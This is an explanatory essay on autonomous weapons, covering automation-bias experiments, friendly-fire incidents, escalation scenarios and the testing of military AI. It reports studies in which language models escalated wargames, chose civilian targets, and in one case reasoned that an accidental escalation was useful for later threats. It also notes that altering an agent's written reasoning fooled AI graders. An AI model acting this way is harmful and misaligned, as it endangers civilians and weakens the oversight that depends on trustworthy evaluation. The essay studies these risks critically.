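Distrust also does damage. In the earlier example of a town with 20 fighters, 49 of the 68 people the software marked were civilians. An operator who checks those marks will soon learn that most are wrong and may start dismissing them all, including the 19 that are right. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

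In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. The Navy's inquiry found that crew members reported the airliner was descending while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

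### An experiment with 9,000 people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a few features of its shape.

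Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

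How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background switched in about 20% of cases, those with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners are wary, people with a little knowledge overestimate the technology and their understanding of it, and experts know when to check.

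The curve is real but shallow. Switching is also only a rough measure of automation bias, because a person who switches after correct advice has done the right thing. There is little evidence about real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

The participants also did little better than guessing, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when chance would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no good way to judge the advice. Each extra practice round that people got right made them about one percentage point less likely to switch after AI advice, while harder rounds made them 3.5 points more likely to switch. So operators will probably rely on a weapon most in confusing situations, where it is least reliable if people are behaving in unfamiliar ways.

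### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

| | General public | Cadets |
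|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they got it (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Among the public, that description made almost no difference.

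The last row is doubtful evidence of the widespread aversion to algorithms that Kahn and colleagues see in cadets and the public alike. Its percentages are based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the number of easier rounds in which people would have received AI advice of any kind (roughly 1,560 and 524). The totals may therefore include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to switch.

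The evidence for a difference in following wrong advice is stronger, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and these cadets volunteered. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar, and they were far better at recognising the aircraft. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, which makes recognition skill and familiarity with AI less likely explanations. However, the cadets were not under fire, and none had spent 23 hours watching a screen before the test.

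### Robots that have only worked with themselves

In the cases so far, a machine gave advice and a person accepted or rejected it. A robot that moves alongside soldiers has to coordinate with them, and the way engineers train it can make it bad at this.

Engineers often train a policy for teamwork by self-play, the method used to train KataGo, in which the policy practises with copies of itself. Suppose two robots with the same policy meet in a narrow corridor, where they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. If both happen to keep left early in training, training strengthens that choice until they always keep left and never collide. A soldier who keeps right will then walk into the robot every time. The robot never practised with a partner who kept right, so it has not learned to watch which way the other person is going.

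Perfect play in a zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, but a cooperative game offers no such guarantee because the score depends on both partners following compatible plans.

Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues demonstrated the problem in their 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a video game based on *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen to make and serve soup. Policies trained by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people. The researchers then trained a model to imitate recorded human play and trained a new policy with that model as its partner. The new policy did better with real people overall, even though the imitation was crude.

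Later methods need no recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse, Kevin McKee and colleagues trained many separate policies, kept copies from early in training when they were still clumsy, and trained one final policy to work with all of them. In a study with 114 people, the final policy scored higher than policies trained by self-play or with an imitation of human players, and the participants preferred it as a partner. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues returned to self-play but used a very wide range of kitchens, so that no single routine would work in all of them. They also reported better results with real people than earlier methods.

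These results are much better than those from 2019, but they come from volunteers playing a harmless game. The earlier policy failed with a cook who did not circle the kitchen clockwise, which shows that a policy can be a good partner in one test and fail badly in another. An infantry squad under fire will abandon its usual formation, and a robot that has learned to expect that formation may block a doorway or drive across someone's line of fire.

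### How much training and design help

The West Point result is the best available estimate of the effect of training, but it is optimistic. If the whole gap were due to training, training would cut the share of wrong advice that people follow from about 18% to 8%, raising c in the formula from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures assume that people had judged the aircraft correctly before the advice arrived, which real operators often won't have done.

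The Army's experience with Patriot is less encouraging. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training and criticised "rote drills". In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software along with a larger command team, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to decide whether to fire. Hawley's team watched the crews complete their training events without reaching the required standard. In the test, the crews then made friendly-fire errors much like those of 2003. An Army evaluation concluded that the existing training did not adequately prepare operators for the new software.

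By 2017 crews were practising with cases like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became expert, and that crews repeated the old errors whenever a test departed from its script. He gives no error rates, so we cannot tell how much the changes helped.

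In December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea. It missed one and hit the other, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable. According to the article, they found that the captain had little awareness of the situation and that there was a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

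Some design changes are cheap and don't depend on anyone's vigilance. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning and that aircraft should test their IFF with a controller after take-off. Either measure might have saved the Tornado. A launcher that needed one command to become ready and another to fire would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown as Hawley describes it, though it would respond more slowly to a real missile.

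Having the machine explain its output is a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs work best when they make people check the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. They also cite an older finding that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

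More accurate machines are still worth having, even if they make operators complacent. If a machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the share of its mistakes that operators catch falls from 50% to 10%, uncaught errors drop from 2.5% to 0.9% of encounters. But complacency becomes dangerous when the surroundings change. If the same machine is wrong in 40% of unfamiliar encounters and its operators still catch only 10% of its mistakes, 36% of those encounters end in an error.

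In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) rely on people's practical judgement. They think armies can develop it through experience and good character but can't reduce it to rules. In their example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon and prevents a tragedy. This works if the person has a video and time to watch it. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason not to use it up on hundreds of false alarms. An army that follows their advice would have to give its operators fewer alarms and more time for each one, and keep them in the job long enough to learn when the machine is usually wrong.

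## Can a machine that misreads people start or widen a war?

When American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the governments involved were allies and held inquiries. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival country at peace, its leaders might have had only hours to decide whether they were under attack.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), Forrest Morgan and colleagues distinguish two ways a conflict can grow without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a shot at the wrong target. Inadvertent escalation starts when one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line the other side holds.

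An autonomous weapon can cause accidental or inadvertent escalation. The escalation is accidental if the weapon's software mistakes a ferry for a warship and sinks it. It is inadvertent if a navy orders armed uncrewed boats to turn back every ship near a disputed island, the boats work perfectly, and the rival government regards this as a blockade and therefore an act of war. Better recognition software might have prevented the sinking, but the navy could have prevented the second crisis only by understanding its rival better.

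*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that each part affects the next with no slack in between. The paper also lists "flash war", an unplanned interaction between opposing systems that develops faster than people can follow, as a possible cause of failure.

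### An encounter at sea

Suppose Country A patrols a disputed strait with an armed uncrewed ship set to defend itself automatically. A frigate from Country B, with 150 sailors on board, is following the ship. When a small fishing boat appears in front of the frigate, the captain avoids it by speeding up and turning hard towards the uncrewed ship.

The ship's sensors miss the fishing boat. Its software learned to recognise attacks by training on naval exercises, in which vessels that turned and accelerated like this were usually about to fire. The ship launches a missile four seconds after the turn.

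The frigate's defensive gun destroys the missile, but debris kills two sailors. Country B has also set a coastal missile battery to automatic during the crisis. The battery calculates where the missile came from and fires back. One of its missiles flies past the uncrewed ship, locks on to a patrol boat behind it and kills 12 of Country A's sailors. All this takes about a minute, and ministers in both capitals hear about it ten minutes later.

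Country A's leaders know that their ship fired first, but not why. They phone Country B to say it was a malfunction, but they would say the same if they had ordered the attack and then regretted it.

The frigate's captain would not have known from existing rules how to behave. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the think tank CNAS, ran a wargame on such encounters. According to Breaking Defense, he found that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

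Country B's leaders cannot work out Country A's intentions from the shot alone. Suppose that before the incident they would have given a deliberate attack that day and a malfunction that looked like one a 1% chance each. After the shot, the two explanations are equally likely. If Country A had persuaded them that its ships hardly ever fail, and they had put the chance of a malfunction at only 0.1%, the same shot would be 91% likely to be deliberate. A reputation for reliability therefore makes a real malfunction harder to believe. A malfunction would be even harder to believe if a shared fault made several ships fire at once, because they would appear to be following a plan.

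### Which of these steps have happened before

The first step is for a machine to mistake an ordinary manoeuvre for an attack, as Patriot's computer did when the British Tornado began its descent.

The second step is conjecture, because there is no well-documented case of two opposing autonomous weapons provoking each other into opening fire. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down by 5% or 6% within minutes. According to the regulators' report, prices steadied after a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Nobody has the authority to impose a similar pause on two rival navies, as an exchange can on its traders.

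Evidence on the third step, in which leaders mistake an error for a deliberate attack, is mixed. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, many Iranian leaders believed that the United States had done it deliberately. Yet Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think that fear of open American intervention was one reason. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, and India admitted the mistake two days later. That missile was unarmed and killed nobody, so Pakistan's leaders had an easier decision than Country B's leaders would have.

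### How speed removes the pause

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. A machine built to respond within seconds would have allowed for the small number of missiles only if its designers had anticipated that possibility.

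The effect of speed depends on how strongly each side replies. Let g be the strength of each reply relative to the act it answers, and let n be the number of replies before a person can intervene. The last reply is then gⁿ times as strong as the first act.

Suppose people need five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, while the machines reply every 20 seconds, which allows 15 replies. If each reply is 20% stronger than the one before, the last is about 15 times as strong as the original act. If people had to approve every reply and only two took place in that time, the last would be 1.44 times as strong. But if each reply is 20% weaker than the one before, the 15th is only about 4% as strong as the original act. Speed is therefore dangerous when both sides tend to hit back harder, but it can end a clash sooner when their replies tend to get weaker.

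A navy could program its weapons to retaliate with less force, but it might worry that a rival would take advantage. It also can't give up speed altogether, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, the risk of escalation is relatively low for defences that intercept missiles, provided people can step in, and possibly higher for offensive weapons. In the encounter above, the frigate's gun only protected the ship, whereas the coastal battery widened the fight by firing back.

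### Why a machine may miss restraint

People often show restraint by not doing something. A captain who wants to avoid a fight may stop following a ship, keep the guns pointed away from it, or let a damaged vessel leave. A weapon's target profile describes what an attack looks like, so its software may have no label for such behaviour. Training data on restraint are probably scarce too, because an encounter in which two crews decide not to shoot leaves little for engineers to label.

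Some signals of restraint also resemble attacks. A shot across a ship's bow is a warning, and a human captain will usually understand that the gunner missed on purpose. Software that detects a shot and a shell landing nearby may count both as evidence of an attack.

RAND, an American research organisation, expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This is reasonable, but RAND did not measure it. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, goes further, arguing that replacing human empathy and intuition with AI in strategic decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing". That seems too confident, because people also misread each other badly, including in RAND's wargame.

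### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the game, which was set in a future where China dominated East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance China's power, and every side had autonomous weapons.

In the game described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. American and Japanese ships then exercised near disputed islands with their missile defences set to fully automatic, but China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

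China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was lost. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Nobody had died by this point. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, and China replied with a full-scale missile attack that caused casualties in the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

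In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the report's lead author, Yuna Wong, recalls that the first human deaths in the wargame "really raised the temperature" and that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that players signalled resolve by switching their weapons to a more automatic mode.

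RAND thinks escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people face the danger. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The allies' caution put them at a disadvantage, because China could choose when to escalate and they could only react.

The moves illustrate inadvertent escalation well. A machine's plan baffled the other side, and China apparently saw attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk when its opponents did not. The moves are weaker evidence about the role of speed, because the first deaths came after the American and Japanese sides decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and there is no sign in the published sequence that they had only seconds to decide.

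The game also contained no real weapons, so people had to decide how the machines would behave. Another group of players might have ignored the lone destroyer or offered to negotiate. Planners can use a single game to find a route to war they had not considered, but not to estimate how likely that route is. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games.

### Older experiments with language models

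Armed forces are also trying out language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as advisers. Several researchers have tested how such models handle an imaginary crisis. The models read a description of the crisis and write an answer, while the uncrewed ship's software turns sensor readings into movement and fire. These experiments are therefore evidence about the advice leaders might receive after an incident, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a ship would fire by mistake.

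*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

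All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. In that version, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and some games had sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. The exact rates are out of date, but that gap suggests that a model's training strongly affects how readily it escalates.

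In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in a game that resembles the encounter at sea. An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews, and the team recommends what to do next.

The researchers recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate other teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how particular leaders will behave.

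The results for the human experts are less dated. Their recommendations did not change significantly with the AI weapon's accuracy or its crew's training, but they did change with China's reaction to the misfire. Teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions still had a 65% probability of choosing aggressive ones after the misfire, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. So people do not reliably calm down after an accident, even when their own side caused it. But every team played the United States, so the game does not show how the victims' government would judge American intentions.

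### Newer models and nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, and the action could differ from the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

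The rules help explain these results. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player was sometimes also told that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The 95% figure is not a forecast of what a government using these models would do.

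Payne's simulated accidents are more relevant to the encounter at sea. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher on the ladder. At 10% per action, ten such actions would give a 65% chance of at least one accident. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In some cases, a model's reasoning described its own accident as possibly useful because it made a later deliberate threat more believable.

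Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a lower level of escalation.

Deadlines seemed to matter too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two sets of games had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that behaves cautiously in a test without a deadline could behave differently in an emergency.

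*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9%.

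All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a good adviser's recommendation should not depend on the order. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction. Gemini did so 0.9 times per simulation on average and LLaMA 3.47 times. The models' average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An army could therefore reduce the danger by choosing a different model, but none of the three avoided civilian targets altogether.

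Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions may also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model with little safety training to repeat part of Rivera's experiment. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

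Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that the older findings partly reflected careless use. But they ran each version only ten times, and a model that launches no nuclear attacks in ten games could still have a true rate of about one game in four. The model also still escalated during the games, though more slowly.

### Lost drones and machines that don't panic

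Autonomous weapons might also make crises less dangerous, because a machine doesn't panic and has no life to protect. Under extreme stress, crew members on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending, although their ship's data correctly showed it climbing.

Payne suggests the opposite, that fear may help prevent nuclear war. He points to the intense fear that President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev felt during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and observes that the models' output mostly described nuclear weapons as practical tools. The two arguments are compatible, because fear can make a gunner shoot too soon and can also make a president hesitate to start a war.

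There is better evidence that governments react less strongly when they lose a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by having groups of security professionals play similar crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. Those who lost a drone chose milder responses. This fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off airstrikes that he had been told might kill 150 people. He said the strikes would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

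Lin-Greenberg also argues that leaders are more willing to send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew. More missions mean more chances for an incident, and an opponent may feel freer to shoot at a machine, as China did in RAND's game. Clashes could therefore become more frequent, even if the responses to them are milder.

His drones also had remote pilots, and his result is about reactions to the loss of a machine. It suggests that Country A would react mildly to losing its uncrewed ship, but it does not show how Country B would react after that ship caused the deaths of two Country B sailors.

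The result does suggest a safer setting for the ship, however. Country A could program it not to fire until something had hit it. If the frigate really was attacking, Country A would lose a ship with nobody on board, whereas the frigate's captain could hardly be expected to take the same risk with 150 sailors. But a rival who learned of the setting could ram, board or capture such ships without being shot at.

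## How can a system be tested when people cannot be scripted?

Before sending its uncrewed ship into the strait, Country A's navy could have staged thousands of practice encounters and counted how often the ship fired by mistake. The count might well have been zero if none of the practice captains had swerved to avoid a fishing boat. Testers can repeat a scripted encounter as often as they like, but they can only script situations they have thought of.

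### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A system that gets through n trials without failing may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly work out the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the limit is 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

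Trials of this kind cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Sifakis writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Demonstrating that rate by trials would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years for one machine. In a similar calculation for self-driving cars, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND found in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven about that far in total by June 2026.

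A weapon could reasonably meet a lower standard than one failure in 100 million hours, since nobody expects that of a soldier. But even a claimed failure rate of 0.1% holds only for the kinds of behaviour in the trials. In the earlier example, 5% of field encounters were unfamiliar and the system failed in 40% of those. Its true failure rate is therefore at least 2%, or 20 times the limit that 3,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish. A random sample of 3,000 field encounters would have included about 150 unfamiliar ones and 60 failures, so the absence of failures means that the testers' sample was not random.

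The trials may not be independent either. If 30 volunteers each walk past a sensor 100 times, the 3,000 trials cover only 30 people's habits. For a failure that depends on who is walking, the effective sample size is closer to 30, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10%.

### Choosing what to test

To avoid leaving things out, testers can list what can vary, such as the light, people's clothing, what they carry and how they move. Ten such factors with four values each produce more than a million combinations. Testers can't stage them all, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as darkness together with carrying a child. These tests will catch many failures that depend on one or two factors. They may miss a failure that occurs only when five particular values combine, and they will miss anything that nobody put on the list, such as two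 people under a cardboard box.

Carmakers limit what they have to test by declaring the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar limit for military software, which they call a "mission envelope". They acknowledge that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, and that an enemy will try to make the description wrong. A weapon's envelope might limit it to attacking armoured vehicles in daylight, inside a set area with no civilians present. Even if an army keeps the weapon inside that area, it can't make civilians stay out.

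Testers must also know the right answer for every scene, and sometimes people disagree about what it is. The ICRC and the United States, for example, disagree about when an army may attack a farmer who plants bombs at night. Two armies could therefore run the same trial and mark it differently. A test report should state which reading of the law the testers used.

Some developers use a language model to mark the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, made such models wrongly approve its work up to 90% more often. They recommend using automated marking to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

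### Simulated people

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, estimate that an AI system may need thousands of simulated flights or test cases to establish statistical confidence in it. A computer could run a million encounters between a drone and simulated villagers. If the drone never failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.0003%, but only for villagers who behave like the simulated ones.

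Engineers can program simulated villagers with rules such as the social force model, but the villagers will then do only what the rules cover. They can instead train the villagers' behaviour on recordings of real people. If they use the same footage that trained the weapon, the simulation will have the same gaps as the weapon's training data, and the weapon will do well in the test partly for that reason.

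A third option is to have language models play the villagers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and used a language model to simulate each one. The simulations predicted people's answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is a strong result for opinions, but it isn't evidence that the simulations can predict how people would flee a drone. Language models may also produce too little variety, as they did in the wargame run by Lamparth and colleagues.

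Testers can check a simulation by staging some of its scenes with real people and comparing the results. If they match, the simulation is probably reliable for similar scenes, though not for a panic that nobody has staged. Simulation is most useful for finding faults cheaply. If a drone attacks even crudely simulated villagers, it needs more work, but passing the simulation doesn't remove the need to test it with real people.

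### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can also use software to search for scenes that cause failures. In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues did this with a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Their program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It gained points for causing a collision and lost points for movements a pedestrian was unlikely to make, so it found fairly believable ways for the car to hit someone.

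Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. To estimate the rate, testers can make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then correct for this in the results. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, while simulated ones do it once in ten. Each crash that follows a simulated cut-in then counts as one thousandth of a crash. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously, corrected for it in this way, and reported that testing a self-driving car became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

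The correction depends on knowing how often real people do the dangerous thing. Researchers have recorded enough ordinary driving to estimate how often drivers cut in, but they have no comparable figure for people fleeing an armed drone. No stable figure exists for enemy fighters, because a trick used once in 10,000 encounters this month may be taught to all of them next month if it works.

A search that finds no weaknesses is also only mildly reassuring. After researchers blocked the first successful attack on the Go program KataGo, a second search found a better one.

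### Live trials with people free to improvise

In a live trial, people can do things that no programmer thought of, as the Marines did in the Squad X trial. A red team trying to get past the machine needs time to study it, permission to try anything physically safe, and a reward for succeeding. The weapon can carry a camera and record when it would have fired. Testers should also send ordinary walkers past it on the same day, because otherwise they could mistake a detector that misses everybody for one that the red team has fooled.

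One successful attempt by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that there is none. If 20 separate attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 14%, and that limit covers only the kinds of methods the team tried. A different team might think of one that works. Since armies can run only a few such trials, red teams are better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that a weapon has none.

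Civilians are harder to represent than enemies. Volunteers can play villagers, but they know that nobody will shoot them, and testers are not allowed to frighten them badly enough to find out what terrified people do. Testers could write much better scripts by interviewing people who have lived through attacks, as Drury and colleagues did with survivors of the London bombings, but the volunteers would still be following a script.

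### Detecting unfamiliar situations during use

Because tests will miss some behaviour, engineers can also try to make the weapon detect situations unlike those in its training. One common method stores a numerical summary of each training picture. In use, the software raises an alarm if a new picture's summary is too far from the nearest stored ones.

Suppose an alarm detects 80% of unfamiliar encounters and also goes off in 5% of familiar ones. In 1,000 encounters, using the error rates from the earlier example, the results would be:

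| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 950 | 50 |
| Alarms | 47.5 | 40 |
| Encounters without an alarm | 902.5 | 10 |
| Errors without an alarm | 9 | 4 |

If the weapon holds its fire after every alarm, its error rate in the remaining encounters falls from about 3% to 1.4%, but it does not act in nearly 9% of encounters, mostly ordinary ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if delay does little harm, as is usually the case when the possible target is a parked truck.

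The example assumes that unfamiliar situations look unfamiliar, but the villagers in the army truck might not set off the alarm. The method should work better for a man in thermal foil or a lorry painted with zebra stripes. This creates a different weakness, because soldiers who learn that strange patterns make the weapon hold its fire will paint them on their equipment.

### What the machine does when it is unsure

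A drone's fallback might be to hold fire, circle, return to base or ask an operator. Engineers have to test these actions as carefully as the attack, because a fallback can cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over in San Francisco.

Engineers can also put hand-written rules between the learned software and the trigger. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that compare each proposed action with a set of rules and block any action that breaks one. Because the rules are short and explicit, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the checker enforces them. For a weapon, a rule might forbid firing outside a marked area, after a set time, or more than twice.

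These rules work regardless of what people do, but engineers can write them only for things that the machine measures reliably, such as time and ammunition. To enforce a rule against firing at civilians, the checker would have to identify them using the same perception model whose mistakes it was supposed to catch. Even the rule about the marked area depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, which jamming can disrupt.

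### Fielding in stages and reporting incidents

An army can introduce a weapon gradually, perhaps over empty sea first, then along a line of trenches, and near civilians only if the earlier stages go well. Armed forces already grade new technology from level 1, a basic idea, to level 9, a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose extra checks, including on the training data and the users' readiness.

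Each stage provides evidence mainly about how the system performs around the people present at that stage. A thousand good results over trenches add very little to what an army knows about how the weapon will perform in a marketplace, so its first weeks in a town are a new test, however long it has been in service.

Incident reports are meant to catch problems that earlier tests missed. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A House bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents across the department and a framework for deploying AI models faster, MeriTalk reports.

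Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. If operators cancel ten attacks on farm tractors in a month, engineers can correct the fault before the weapon destroys one. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and pilots have a good reason to file them because reporting an honest mistake can protect them from a penalty.

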